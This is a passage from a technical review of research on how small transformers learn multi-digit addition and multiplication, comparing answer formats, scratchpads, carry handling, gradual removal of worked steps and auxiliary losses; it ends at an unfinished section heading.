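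Networks needed more and more examples to learn sums of five, seven and ten digits in the plain format, but roughly the same number at each length in the other three. Similarly, a network that could already add numbers of one length needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn the next in the reversed and scratchpad formats, while in the plain format the number rose with length. A network trained on three-digit sums and then only on plain four-digit sums lost the ability to add shorter numbers. With the detailed scratchpad, it learned the new length and could still add the shorter ones.

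In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) instead calls earlier training on English text an essential prerequisite. He trained networks with about the same number of parameters, apart from their much larger vocabulary tables, on written steps for all four operations. Without earlier training on English text, they got at most 2% of the problems right. He also describes the networks of Lee and colleagues as depending on such training, although their main networks learned addition without it.

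The short training in Kasliwal's comparison may explain much of this difference. Each network trained on arithmetic for only 5,000 steps of about 1,000 tokens, spread over four operations. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, compared with 13 for plain addition in the earlier study, so a network without pretraining first had to learn which tokens occur in arithmetic. Some of his pretrained networks continued to 100,000 steps and got all 25 test additions right, but the comparison does not include a network trained from scratch for that long.

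### Zero-padding and a dollar sign

The reversed examples differ from the plain ones both in the order of the answer's digits and in having a dollar sign at the start and end. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the dollar signs separately by training networks on 10,000 plain examples.

| Answer format | Example | Test sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 112+29=141 | 88.17% |
| Plain, padded with zeros | 112+029=0141 | 97.74% |
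| Plain, with dollar signs | `$112+29=141$` | 97.76% |

The reversed format got 99.97% right with the same number of examples. Adding dollar signs to the plain format closed almost ten of the nearly 12 points between plain and reversed answers. Reversing the answer cut the remaining errors from about one sum in 45 to one in 3,000, and the reversed format also needed fewer examples than the plain format with dollar signs.

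Such a small change probably helps so much because these networks trained on many examples strung together. NanoGPT, the software used to train them, normally cuts such text into blocks at arbitrary places, so a block that begins with 55+448= may contain the end of 555+448=, and the network cannot distinguish the two. A dollar sign marks the true start of a problem. Padding has the same effect, because a first number with only two digits must then be incomplete.

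Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other results fit it. They trained a network on five operations and tested it on plain sums with and without solved examples in front. The examples raised accuracy from 88% to about 97%, whether they were additions or square roots. In a network trained only on addition, examples with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones. The examples could hardly have taught these networks how to add, so some of the errors came from putting the question at the very start of the input.

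### Balancing digits and carries

The choice of examples matters as well as their format. Among random sums of numbers up to 999, only 1 in 10,000 adds two single-digit numbers. The number of carries is uneven too. If every digit is equally likely, about 17% of three-digit sums have no carry, 36% have one, 34% have two and 14% have three.

Nogueira and colleagues had already balanced the lengths of the numbers in their training data, and Lee and colleagues balanced both lengths and carries in theirs. Their standard set of 10,000 examples contains all 100 sums of single digits, 900 sums of two-digit numbers and 9,000 sums of three-digit numbers, with 2,500 examples for each number of carries. They tested the effect of this balancing on zero-padded plain answers.

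| Training examples | All test sums | Two-digit sums | No carry | Three carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.74% | 96.20% | 95.88% | 94.98% |
| More short numbers | 98.13% | 99.70% | 98.87% | 95.93% |
| Equal numbers of carries | 98.29% | 99.70% | 98.38% | 98.22% |

The gain over all test sums is only about half a point, which could easily be chance, since two results for the unpadded plain format (87.18% and 88.17%) differ by more than that. The gain on sums with three carries is larger, at three points, and those are the sums the new examples should help with.

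Balancing examples by their number of carries adds few carry cascades, whereas Quirke and colleagues added cascades directly. The sum 999 + 999 has three carries, but every column generates its own. If the examples with each number of carries are otherwise random, balancing raises the share of three-digit sums in which a carry crosses a propagating column from 9% to only about 12%.

### Do reversed answers help?

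Zhao and colleagues found that their network learned sums of four numbers faster with plain answers than with reversed ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They used the same network design as Lee and colleagues, including the number of parameters and the kind of position code, but the experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
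| Numbers in each sum | two | four |
| Different training examples | 500 to 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choice of examples | balanced | uniformly random |
| Dollar signs | only in the reversed format | none in either format |
| Text in one training sequence | many examples | one example |
| Measure of learning | accuracy for a given number of examples | errors after a given number of steps |

The last row may matter most. A network can need fewer different examples with reversed answers and still need more training steps when examples are plentiful, so both findings could be true of the same network. The results of Nogueira and colleagues are consistent with this, since differences between notations shrank as the data grew.

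The number of addends changes the task itself. The local step has 200 possible inputs when adding two numbers (100 pairs of digits times two possible carries) and 40,000 when adding four (10,000 combinations of digits times four possible carries). The advantage of working locally is therefore much smaller with four numbers.

Plain answers may also suit the order in which these networks learn the digits, from highest to lowest. The network needs the thousands digit to start learning the others, and a plain answer puts that digit first, where the network can use it to predict the rest, while a reversed answer puts it last. Zhao and colleagues describe a conflict between the reversed format and the order in which the network learns most easily, but they did not test whether it causes the delay.

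The dollar signs also point to a difference in how the studies divided their training text. Blocks in the earlier study could begin in the middle of a problem, which may be part of why plain answers did badly. This can't happen when every sequence holds exactly one example. Zhao and colleagues also trained on randomly cut blocks and found the same order of learning, but they don't report which format was faster with those blocks.

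They also trained networks on two numbers in both formats, but again report only the order of learning. A direct test would train networks on two-number sums with a million examples, and on four-number sums with 10,000, using both formats and several seeds. The timing of learning can vary a good deal. It changed only slightly in two reruns of the reversed format with other seeds, but in a separate run the marked stages of learning stretched to 176,000 steps, compared with about 60,000 in the main experiment.

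Kasliwal's experiments don't settle the question, because he did not compare plain with reversed answers. They do show that the number of training steps can be a poor measure of how much training a model has had. When he put a single problem into each block of 256 tokens and filled the rest with padding, addition accuracy after 5,000 steps fell from 84% to 4%. Each step then contained only about 180 useful tokens instead of 1,024. He did not train the padded version for longer to test whether the missing tokens explain the whole drop.

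### Whether the network follows the written steps

Comparing formats can show which is easier to learn from, but it reveals little about the procedure the network learns, even if the format spells one out. Lee and colleagues replaced the answer digits, the carries or both in the short scratchpad with random digits and left the final answer correct. The network still reached full accuracy, though it needed more examples. It had learned to ignore the scratchpad and add directly, so a correct answer after a scratchpad does not prove that the network used it.

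They also let the network write the first two answer digits of a three-digit sum, then either replaced both with random digits or changed only the second by 1, and recorded the network's third digit. With reversed answers, the third digit was never off by more than 1, so the network always added the column's two digits correctly and only sometimes got the carry wrong.

The frequency of these errors gives a clue to how the model finds the carry. The model could look at the previous column's digits and use the written answer digit only when they sum to 9. Or, like Ganesan's hand-set adder, it could always subtract the written digit from that column's sum and check whether the difference is large. The error rates for these two methods are estimates from digit frequencies, with the second method's threshold set halfway between the carry and no-carry cases.

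| Error in the third digit | Written digits random | Second digit off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, reversed answers | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Uses the written digit only for sums of 9 | 5% | 5% |
| Always compares the sum with the written digit | 21% | 9.5% |

The network made far more errors than the first method would produce, and about as many as the second would. Two error rates from one network aren't enough to identify its method, but they make it unlikely that the network sorts columns by whether they generate, propagate or block a carry and checks its own output only when necessary.

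With plain answers, the third digit is the units digit, which depends on only two input digits and no carry. The network got this digit right only 50% of the time when the digits before it were random, so it had not learned to compute it independently of them. It got the digit right 99.85% of the time when the only error was a tens digit off by 1. This result rules out a method like the double-precision adder's, which subtracts the digits already written from the total and would fail in both cases.

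A network that applied one rule to every column should also add correctly when a digit appears in a place where it never appeared in training. To test this, Lee and colleagues left out all training sums with a 5 in the units place. The network then got 66% of such sums right when trained on reversed answers and 77% when trained on plain answers. A network with a completely separate table for the units could only have matched chance, so some of what the tested networks learned about 5 in the other columns carried over, but not all of it.

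The detailed scratchpad spells out a rule that works for numbers of any length, but a network trained on it with numbers of up to three digits failed on the four-digit problem 8465 + 3541. It dropped one digit from each number and added 846 and 351 instead. When the researchers gave it every line of the working, so that it only had to put together the digits of the answer, 12006, it wrote 1206.

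## Experiments where multiplication is not learned

The problem with multiplication first appeared in large language models. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues described a long product as a graph of elementary steps and found that transformers' accuracy fell rapidly as the graph became more complex. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) cite that work in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* and also tested GPT-4 on 100 questions for each combination of number lengths. GPT-4 got 60% of the products right for two three-digit numbers, 6% for two four-digit numbers and none for two five-digit numbers. Also in 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters for arithmetic. According to Bai and colleagues, its accuracy on multiplication levelled off at 95%. This failure is much milder and may not come from training on answers alone, since Qiu and colleagues describe the model as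 taught step by step.

### Four digits that stay wrong

GPT-4 is too large and too poorly documented for researchers to find out why it fails at multiplication, so Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case of the failure. They found it in a transformer with two layers and four heads, trained from random weights to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model reads and writes numbers with the units digit first, so 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 becomes `1338*5105`, followed by `56997714`. The 80,800 training examples cover about one in a thousand of the possible problems.

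A two-layer network got about 1% of products right after 13 passes through the training data, and still about 1% after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The two-layer design is large enough for multiplication, because it learned the task perfectly when its training started with written steps.

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss separately for each answer digit, from $c_0$ (the units) to $c_7$ (the highest). The losses for $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ fell almost to zero right away, and $c_2$ followed later. The losses for $c_3$ to $c_6$ levelled off above zero, in the larger network too. They also measured the gradient of each digit's loss, which training uses to adjust the weights. The gradients for the learned digits soon vanished, while those for the middle digits persisted without reducing their losses.

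However, the network did better than chance on the middle digits. If it had always got the four outer digits right and guessed the other four, its digit accuracy would have been 55%, but it was 81%. That is six or seven correct digits out of eight in an average answer, although hardly any answer had all eight right. Getting six digits right and guessing two would give 78% digit accuracy and 1% exact-match accuracy, close to the reported scores. So the network was probably above chance on some middle digits and close to chance on others, but the loss curves alone don't show which.

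Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply a long number by a single digit. These networks also learned the outer digits before the inner ones, even when the long number had 50 digits.

### Current language models without written steps

Small models of 2026 still fail at multi-digit multiplication when they have to answer at once. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. They limited each answer to ten tokens, which leaves no room for written working.

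| Model | Products right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% |

Almost half of the questions are two-digit by two-digit products, so the models' average accuracy is higher than their accuracy on longer products. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit products right, and Gemma got 2.6%.

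Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak tested larger models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by how many of those digits are not zero. This gives 16 for 47 × 36, 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros, and 100 for two five-digit ones. Accuracy fell steadily as this measure grew and was often close to zero above 100. The models had no trouble reading the numbers, whether as text, images or audio.

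Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. On multiplication, models with little or no reasoning got, on average, fewer than nine of the 15 leading digits right before the first error. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the proprietary ones complied.

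*LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal web test of seven multiplication problems, the largest with two nine-digit factors. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven. No model had solved the largest a year earlier. But the problems never change and have been public since May 2025, and the page doesn't include the reasoning settings or whether the models had tools. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model can compute without tools or written steps.

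### Too few examples

The simplest explanation for the failed network is a shortage of training data, and data clearly matters for shorter products. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained six-layer networks on between 500 and 500,000 of the million products of numbers up to 999, and recorded how many training steps each network needed to reach a given accuracy on new products. Networks with larger training sets needed fewer steps, until beyond a certain size more examples made no difference. With smaller training sets, the networks reached moderate accuracy on their training examples well before they did so on new ones, which suggests that they were memorizing answers.

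The trend held even when the target was 98%, so networks can learn three-digit products from answers alone, with the highest digit first. The curves look better than they otherwise might because the researchers tested on only 80 products at a time, so a network could get one wrong and still pass 98%, and because their averages leave out runs that never reached that mark.

Networks also need more examples to learn multiplication than to learn addition with numbers of the same length. In its main comparison, *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) trains networks on 3% of the million pairs of three-digit numbers (30,000 examples) for multiplication, but on only 0.4% for addition.

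A network trained on too few examples usually answers its training questions correctly but fails on new ones. The network of Bai and colleagues, however, got only about 1% of its *training* products right, so it is not obvious that more data would help.

A larger training set could still help indirectly. So and colleagues found, in a different task (filling in a table that scores how well two strings match), that networks sometimes fitted a larger training set in fewer steps than a smaller one. Apparently the extra examples helped the network find the shared rule, so it had less to memorize. Ruling out the same effect for four-digit products would require training on datasets of several sizes, but the reported runs all use 80,800 examples. Those runs also use a learning rate of 0.00005, whereas So and colleagues lower theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment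 to the weights, so the failed network's weights changed in much smaller steps.

McLeish and colleagues' networks learned 15-digit multiplication, which is the best evidence that the failure is avoidable. But those networks differed from the one that failed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered.

### An unhelpful format, or carries learned last

Reversing the digits of the answer helps when one of the factors is a single digit. Qiu and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply five-digit numbers by one-digit numbers. Reversing the answers raised accuracy from 89.8% to 99.3% with three attention heads, and from 91.1% to 100% with five.

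They traced the errors with plain answers to carries. As Quirke and Barez had done for addition, they split the task into sub-tasks and followed the loss on each. The network first learned products of two digits that produce no carry, then products that do, together with the carry itself. The loss on questions where a column has to add an incoming carry stayed flat until the network could compute carries, then dropped. The network learned the sub-task where columns both receive a carry and pass one on last, and its loss was also the noisiest.

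The product 47134 × 9 = 424206 shows the difficulty. In the units column, 4 × 9 = 36, so 3 is carried to the tens, where it turns 27 into 30 and raises the next carry from 2 to 3. With plain answers, the attention patterns showed the same limit as in the one-layer adder, because the three heads covered only three neighbouring columns at a time.

Qiu and colleagues concluded from this that transformers struggle with multiplication because they have difficulty computing successive carries and storing intermediate results. The explanation about carries fits their task, which multiplies a five-digit number by one digit, but that task has only one partial product in each column, so it is closer to addition than to four-digit multiplication.

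Carries can't fully explain why Bai and colleagues' network failed to learn multiplication. The network already wrote its answers units first, the format that fixed the errors in the simpler task. It also learned $c_1$ and $c_2$, even though $c_2$ requires an incoming carry of up to 17. From $c_3$ onwards, both the carry and the number of partial products are larger, and their effects can't be separated using the loss curves.

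Bolton and colleagues examined 3,542 wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B and found that 92.7% differed from the right digit by an even number, compared with about 44% expected from guessing. A carry that is wrong by 1 changes the next digit by 1, which is odd, so such carries can explain at most 7.3% of these errors. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by exactly 1, as a faulty carry would make them. These columns occur only in the longest products, so the percentages are based on fewer errors.

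The pattern in the tens column is consistent with the model tracking a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in Gemma and Llama. Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

Carries make products harder for language models. In the same study, accuracy fell as more columns produced a carry, and *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger Qwen2.5 models lose more accuracy than smaller ones when a carry occurs. But products with many carries also tend to have large digits and few zeros. Balter and colleagues found that measures that explicitly count carries predict accuracy barely better than their simple digit count.

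Training on worked solutions can fail too. Kasliwal trained a network of 10.6 million parameters on multiplication with worked solutions that split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. It scored 0% on multi-digit products. The partial products were usually right, and the errors came in the last line, where the network had to add as many as nine numbers at once. Kasliwal attributes this to the limited depth of a six-layer transformer. This claim is too strong because circuits of fixed depth can add many numbers, and Zhao and colleagues' six-layer networks learned to add four. A better reading is that the worked solutions helped only with the easy half of the task and still required the network to do the hard half, the long column sums, in a single step.

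### Missing dependencies and a flat loss

Bai and colleagues propose that the network settles in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, without connecting the middle answer digits to all the input digits they depend on. To test this, they changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 questions per pair of digits. In the failed network, the middle answer digits did not respond to the lower input digits as the column rule requires. A probe for the running column total also made much larger errors in the failed network than in the one that had learned to multiply.

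A network that gets $c_4$ wrong must lack some of the right dependence on its input. These tests show where the network's method is incomplete, but they don't explain why training fails to find the missing dependence. The number of dependencies alone can't explain the failure, because the highest digit depends on all 16 partial products and the network learned it almost immediately.

The evidence for a *local* optimum is also indirect. A network whose loss stays flat for 60 passes may be stuck for good, or it may be on a long plateau like the one Zarechnev's small adders went through before they learned to add. The continuing gradients don't show which, because training computes each gradient from a small batch of questions, and single batches still pull the weights in different directions at a point where the average loss can't improve. Bai and colleagues write that the larger network's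 middle digits "never receive the right gradients", which is more precise than saying that they receive none.

The reason may be the same one that held back the lower digits in sums of four numbers, where a partial method did not help the network predict them. So and colleagues studied this effect with elementary cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Under one rule, a single cell gives a slight hint about the result, and transformers learned it quickly. Under another, the result is 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, so knowing only one or two of them does not help predict it. Transformers rarely learned that rule well enough to predict new rows within the training budget.

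A calculation from digit frequencies shows that the lower half of a product lies between these extremes. The calculation measures how well the first number's units digit $a_0$ predicts whether the sum of a column's partial products, before the carry is added, is odd or even. When the other digits are random, the sum is even half the time if $a_0$ is odd, but if $a_0$ is even, the chance depends on the column.

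| Column | Partial products | Chance of an even result if $a_0$ is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 56% |

The hint from a single digit halves with every column, and the failed network stopped at the fourth. A network that has learned part of the method for $c_3$ therefore gains almost nothing from it, so training has little signal to follow. The hint concerns only whether digits are odd or even, and carries blur it further, so the match with the curves may be partly luck. The halving would still explain why the same two-layer network learned the task when Bai and colleagues rewarded it for predicting the running column totals, which training on answers alone doesn't reward.

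On this view, the dependencies matter because the network has to combine many digits before using any of them improves its predictions. This explanation still attributes the failure to these dependencies, as Bai and colleagues do, but emphasizes the lack of intermediate rewards rather than the distance between tokens.

### A grid of partial products

Wei (2026) rejects this diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. He argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row as input to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. In a different layout, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells.

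The layout for multiplying two $n$-bit binary numbers is a grid. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the partial product $a_i \times b_j$, and the $n$ rows below these are empty. At every step, each value moves one row down and one column to the left, so the product of $a_i$ and $b_j$ reaches the left edge in row $i+j$, the row for its place value. Each cell on the left edge divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder, and passes the quotient to the row below as a carry.

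For 3 × 3, both numbers are 11 in binary:

| Step | Left edge, from the 1s row to the 8s row | Next to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The final edge contains a 1 in the 1s row and a 1 in the 8s row, which makes 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters to carry out this rule. It updates each cell by reading the three-by-three block around it. After every step, a program rounds the result to a whole number, which stops small errors from building up. Training used numbers of two to six bits and took about 15 seconds. The automaton then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest in training, without an error. The tests used 50 random pairs for each length above 16 bits. All ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded,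 but only three in ten did when the automaton had 81 parameters.

The result shows that the steps of long multiplication are easy to learn once somebody has separated them, but it doesn't test whether a network can find them from questions and answers. The grid already contains every partial product when the network starts, and the position of each one determines where it belongs. In training, a program first runs the correct rule for a random number of steps, and the network then learns to predict the next state from the true one. By contrast, the network of Bai and colleagues had to discover which digits to multiply, where to put the results and how to carry, with only the final product to learn from.

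Wei also tried three transformers, a Mamba network (which scans its input in sequence) and a simple network that treats each cell separately, all on the same grid with the same training. None worked beyond the training lengths. He reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them. This can't be right for the simple network, because the next state depends on neighbouring cells that it doesn't read. The transformers failed when repeating a learned step on grids larger than any in training, so this result doesn't show whether they can learn four-digit products at a fixed length.

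Wei disagrees with Bai and colleagues less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei grants that the dependency is real when a transformer processes the numbers as a row of tokens, which is the only case Bai and colleagues studied. On the grid, a high bit of the product still depends on the lowest bits of both numbers, but this dependency is spread over a number of steps that grows with the length of the numbers. A transformer that writes only the answer has a fixed number of layers for each digit.

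## Training signals that make multiplication learnable

Wei's grid makes multiplication easy by giving the network every partial product in the right place. Other researchers left the two numbers as a row of digits and changed the training instead. Several of these changes give near-perfect accuracy on products that the failed networks could not learn.

### Written steps that disappear

In implicit chain-of-thought training, the examples at first contain worked steps between the question and the answer, and the training program then deletes these steps bit by bit. Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer, four-head design that had failed on plain answers, again from random weights. Their worked steps multiply by one digit at a time and add up the rows, as in school, but with every number written units first. Apart from some separator signs, the example for 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 looks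 like this:

```
Question   1338*5105
Steps      55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614
Answer     56997714
```

The first row is 8331 × 5 = 41,655, written as 55614. The second is 8331 × 10 = 83,310, padded with a zero to six digits. The brackets hold the subtotal of these two rows, 124,965. The hundreds digit of 5015 is 0, so the third row is all zeros and the subtotal stays the same. The last row is 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000, and adding it to the subtotal gives the answer.

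The steps are 46 tokens long. At each new epoch, or pass through the training data, the program deletes eight more tokens from the left.

| Epoch | Steps still in the example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` | 46 |
| 2 | `3380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` | 38 |
| 3 | `421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` | 30 |
| 4 | `0000(5694210)+00055614` | 22 |
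| 5 | `4210)+00055614` | 14 |
| 6 | `055614` | 6 |
| 7 onwards | none | 0 |

In the second epoch, the network no longer writes the first row, but it still has to write the subtotal 569421, which includes that row. To get it right, the network has to work out the missing row internally. Each later epoch adds to this hidden part of the work, until the network writes the answer directly after the question. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the step tokens, $y$ is the answer and $s$ is the number of tokens deleted so far, the loss is

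$-\log P(z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m, y \mid x)$.

After 13 epochs, the network got all 1,000 test products right. From the seventh epoch on, it trained on the same text as the network that had failed, so the two differed only in their weights at that point. Training on plain answers can therefore preserve and refine a method even though it fails to produce that method from scratch.

### Longer products and unstable training

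*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this way of deleting the steps. It replaced a more complicated method from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), in which one network writes out its steps and a second learns to imitate the first one's internal states. Deng, Choi and Shieber fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, on 808,000 products for each length.

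| Digits | Tokens in the steps | All steps written | Answers only | Imitating internal states | Steps deleted gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | not reported | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | not reported | 99% |

With answer-only training on four-digit products, GPT-2 Small scored 29%, while Bai and colleagues' network scored 1%. GPT-2 Small is much larger, had already trained on ordinary text, and saw ten times as many products. Answer-only training therefore fails less completely at four digits than the 1% suggests, although GPT-2 Small also drops to 1% at five digits.

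On nine-digit multiplication, the network that answers directly is 11 times faster than the one that writes all its steps. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small still had to write some of the steps, but it got over 70% of the answers right at four times the speed of writing them all.

Training time grows with the length of the steps. Deleting the 246 step tokens of a nine-digit example takes 31 epochs at eight tokens per epoch. Deng and colleagues write that the steps grow exponentially with the number of digits, but the token counts they report grow roughly with its square.

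The training is also fragile. Each deletion changes the text the network has to predict, which makes the loss jump. Deng and colleagues reduce this jump in two ways. They reset the accumulated gradient statistics, and in about 2% of cases they delete at least one extra token at random, so that the network trains on the next stage early. On seven-digit products, leaving out either measure made accuracy fall to zero and stay there. Training also failed when the program deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight.

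Deleting the steps starting from the last worked much worse than starting from the first. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so the network would have to compute them in the few positions just before the answer, while it can spread the work of the first steps over the whole question.

Even with all these measures, the seven-digit network's accuracy dropped to zero at one point before recovering. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in the random seed, one produced a network that could multiply and the other did not. The accuracies in the table therefore don't show how often the method succeeds.

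### Why deleting the steps can work

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of training on simpler tasks, including one they could analyse mathematically. In that task, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd, and it has to learn which bits matter. As with the odd-or-even rule that So and colleagues tested, answers alone provide almost no training signal.

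The worked steps for this task give the result for the first relevant bit, then for the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous step and one new bit, and that bit is easy to find. When the program deletes the first step, the network has to write the result for two bits directly. It can already use one of them, so it only has to learn to use the other. The later deletions work the same way.

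Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way ends up correct on every input, with training time that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed component that distinguishes odd from even sums and that its weights are rounded after each stage.

They also trained ordinary transformers to add up to 25 numbers modulo a fixed number. Answer-only training failed, but training with deleted steps often succeeded, even with a single layer. With the same number of parameters, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, so each deleted step probably doesn't turn into a layer. Multiplication also supports this, since Bai and colleagues' network replaced 46 step tokens with two layers.

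The order of the stages may not matter much either. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on a random mix of examples with all, a few or none of the steps, each labeled with the length of its steps. The networks learned both to answer directly and to write out every step. If the same is true of multiplication, the benefit comes from the easier examples and not from withdrawing them gradually.

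When the input numbers came from a different distribution than the training data, however, networks trained by deleting steps did much worse than networks that still wrote their steps. Bai and colleagues and Deng and colleagues each tested on 1,000 held-out products per length, too few to reveal errors on rare carry patterns.

### Rewarding the running column total

Bai and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't use written steps. They propose that the failed network lacks the right connections to the input digits. If so, training it to compute the running column totals should help, because computing them requires those connections.

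| Column of 8331 × 5015 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running column total | 5 | 16 | 19 | 49 | 27 | 17 | 41 | 4 |
| Answer digit | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

To reward the network for these totals, Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At the position where the network predicts the digit of column $k$, the readout for head $h$ multiplies the head's output vector by learned weights and adds up the results to get a single number, $z_k^h$. The auxiliary loss is the average squared difference between these numbers and the true totals $t_k$:

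$L_{\text{aux}} = \dfrac{1}{2} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \dfrac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - t_k\right)^2$.

Training then minimizes $L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the standard next-token loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. The training text contains no written intermediate steps, and the network does not use the readouts to produce its answer.

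With this loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, as the failed network had, then columns 2, 3, 4 and 6, and column 5 last.

A rough calculation suggests why the squared error helps so much. Column 3 has four partial products, each made from different digits, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the column's total. A network that learns only one of them can reduce its squared error in that column by about a quarter, but this would hardly reduce the usual loss.

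Adding the auxiliary loss tested the diagnosis, because no extra loss could have helped if two layers were too few for multiplication. But the loss specifies both which quantity to compute and at which position, and it also rewards partial progress. Its success doesn't show which of these the failed network lacked, or whether the distance between the digits was ever the problem. Training with a less useful target, such as the column sum without the incoming carry, would help separate these explanations.

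The fix is also specific to multiplication, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever writes the loss has to know the column rule, compute the eight totals for every training example and assign each to the right position. For most tasks, nobody knows what the corresponding quantity would be.

### Reversed answers, more layers and simpler examples

Qiu and colleagues changed the order of the answer digits, the number of layers and the share of simple examples in the training data, without giving their networks any intermediate values. With all three changes, a small transformer got over 99.9% of five-digit by five-digit products right, compared with about 0% for one-layer networks. When the answer digits were reversed, adding layers beyond about four did not improve accuracy.

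Reversing the answers is not enough by itself. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* that it gave no clear gain in one-layer networks when both numbers had several digits, although it had helped when one factor was a single digit. A single layer's MLP has to do all the multiplying, adding and carrying for an answer digit at once, whereas a second layer can collect partial products that the first has computed.

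The simple examples may matter because long products consist of simpler ones. Shen and colleagues report that, even with zero-padding and reversed products, their models needed enough examples with a one-digit second factor to learn multiplication. They therefore changed the second factor to a single digit in every third training example. Random sampling rarely produces such examples, since only one in 10,000 of the numbers below 100,000 has a single digit. Deng and colleagues trained only on numbers of the full length, so their data contained none. They mention that Shen and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps by mixing short and long products.

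Answer-only training can teach multiplication if the training data contain the right mix of products, so its failure in other cases doesn't mean that a network always needs to be given the intermediate values. These results don't show which change was decisive. The mix of examples is a good candidate, because Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed despite having reversed answers and plenty of layers, but the networks differed in other ways too.

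### Written steps with a missing part

Worked steps help only if they break up the difficult part of the task. Kasliwal's network failed at the final sum, the one step that his worked solutions left whole. For 983 × 43, it had the right partial products but added them like this:

36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992

The correct sum is 42,269. Deng and colleagues' steps include a subtotal after almost every row, so the network never has to add more than two numbers at a time.

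Kasliwal's score of 0% comes from only 25 test products, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 14%. On a test of 1,000 products, a quarter of which had a one-digit factor, the same network got 11.2% right. After another 20,000 training steps, it got 2.5% right.

Kasliwal proposes adding the partial products in pairs, starting with 36000 + 2700 = 38700 and then 38700 + 3200 = 41900, but he did not test this. The perfect scores of GPT-2 Small with written subtotals make the idea promising. However, his network also had other disadvantages. It read many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, and in tests the program drew each token at random according to its probability instead of choosing the most likely one, so one unlucky draw in a long series of steps could spoil the answer. Kasliwal also trained each version only once.

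### Showing attention which digits belong together

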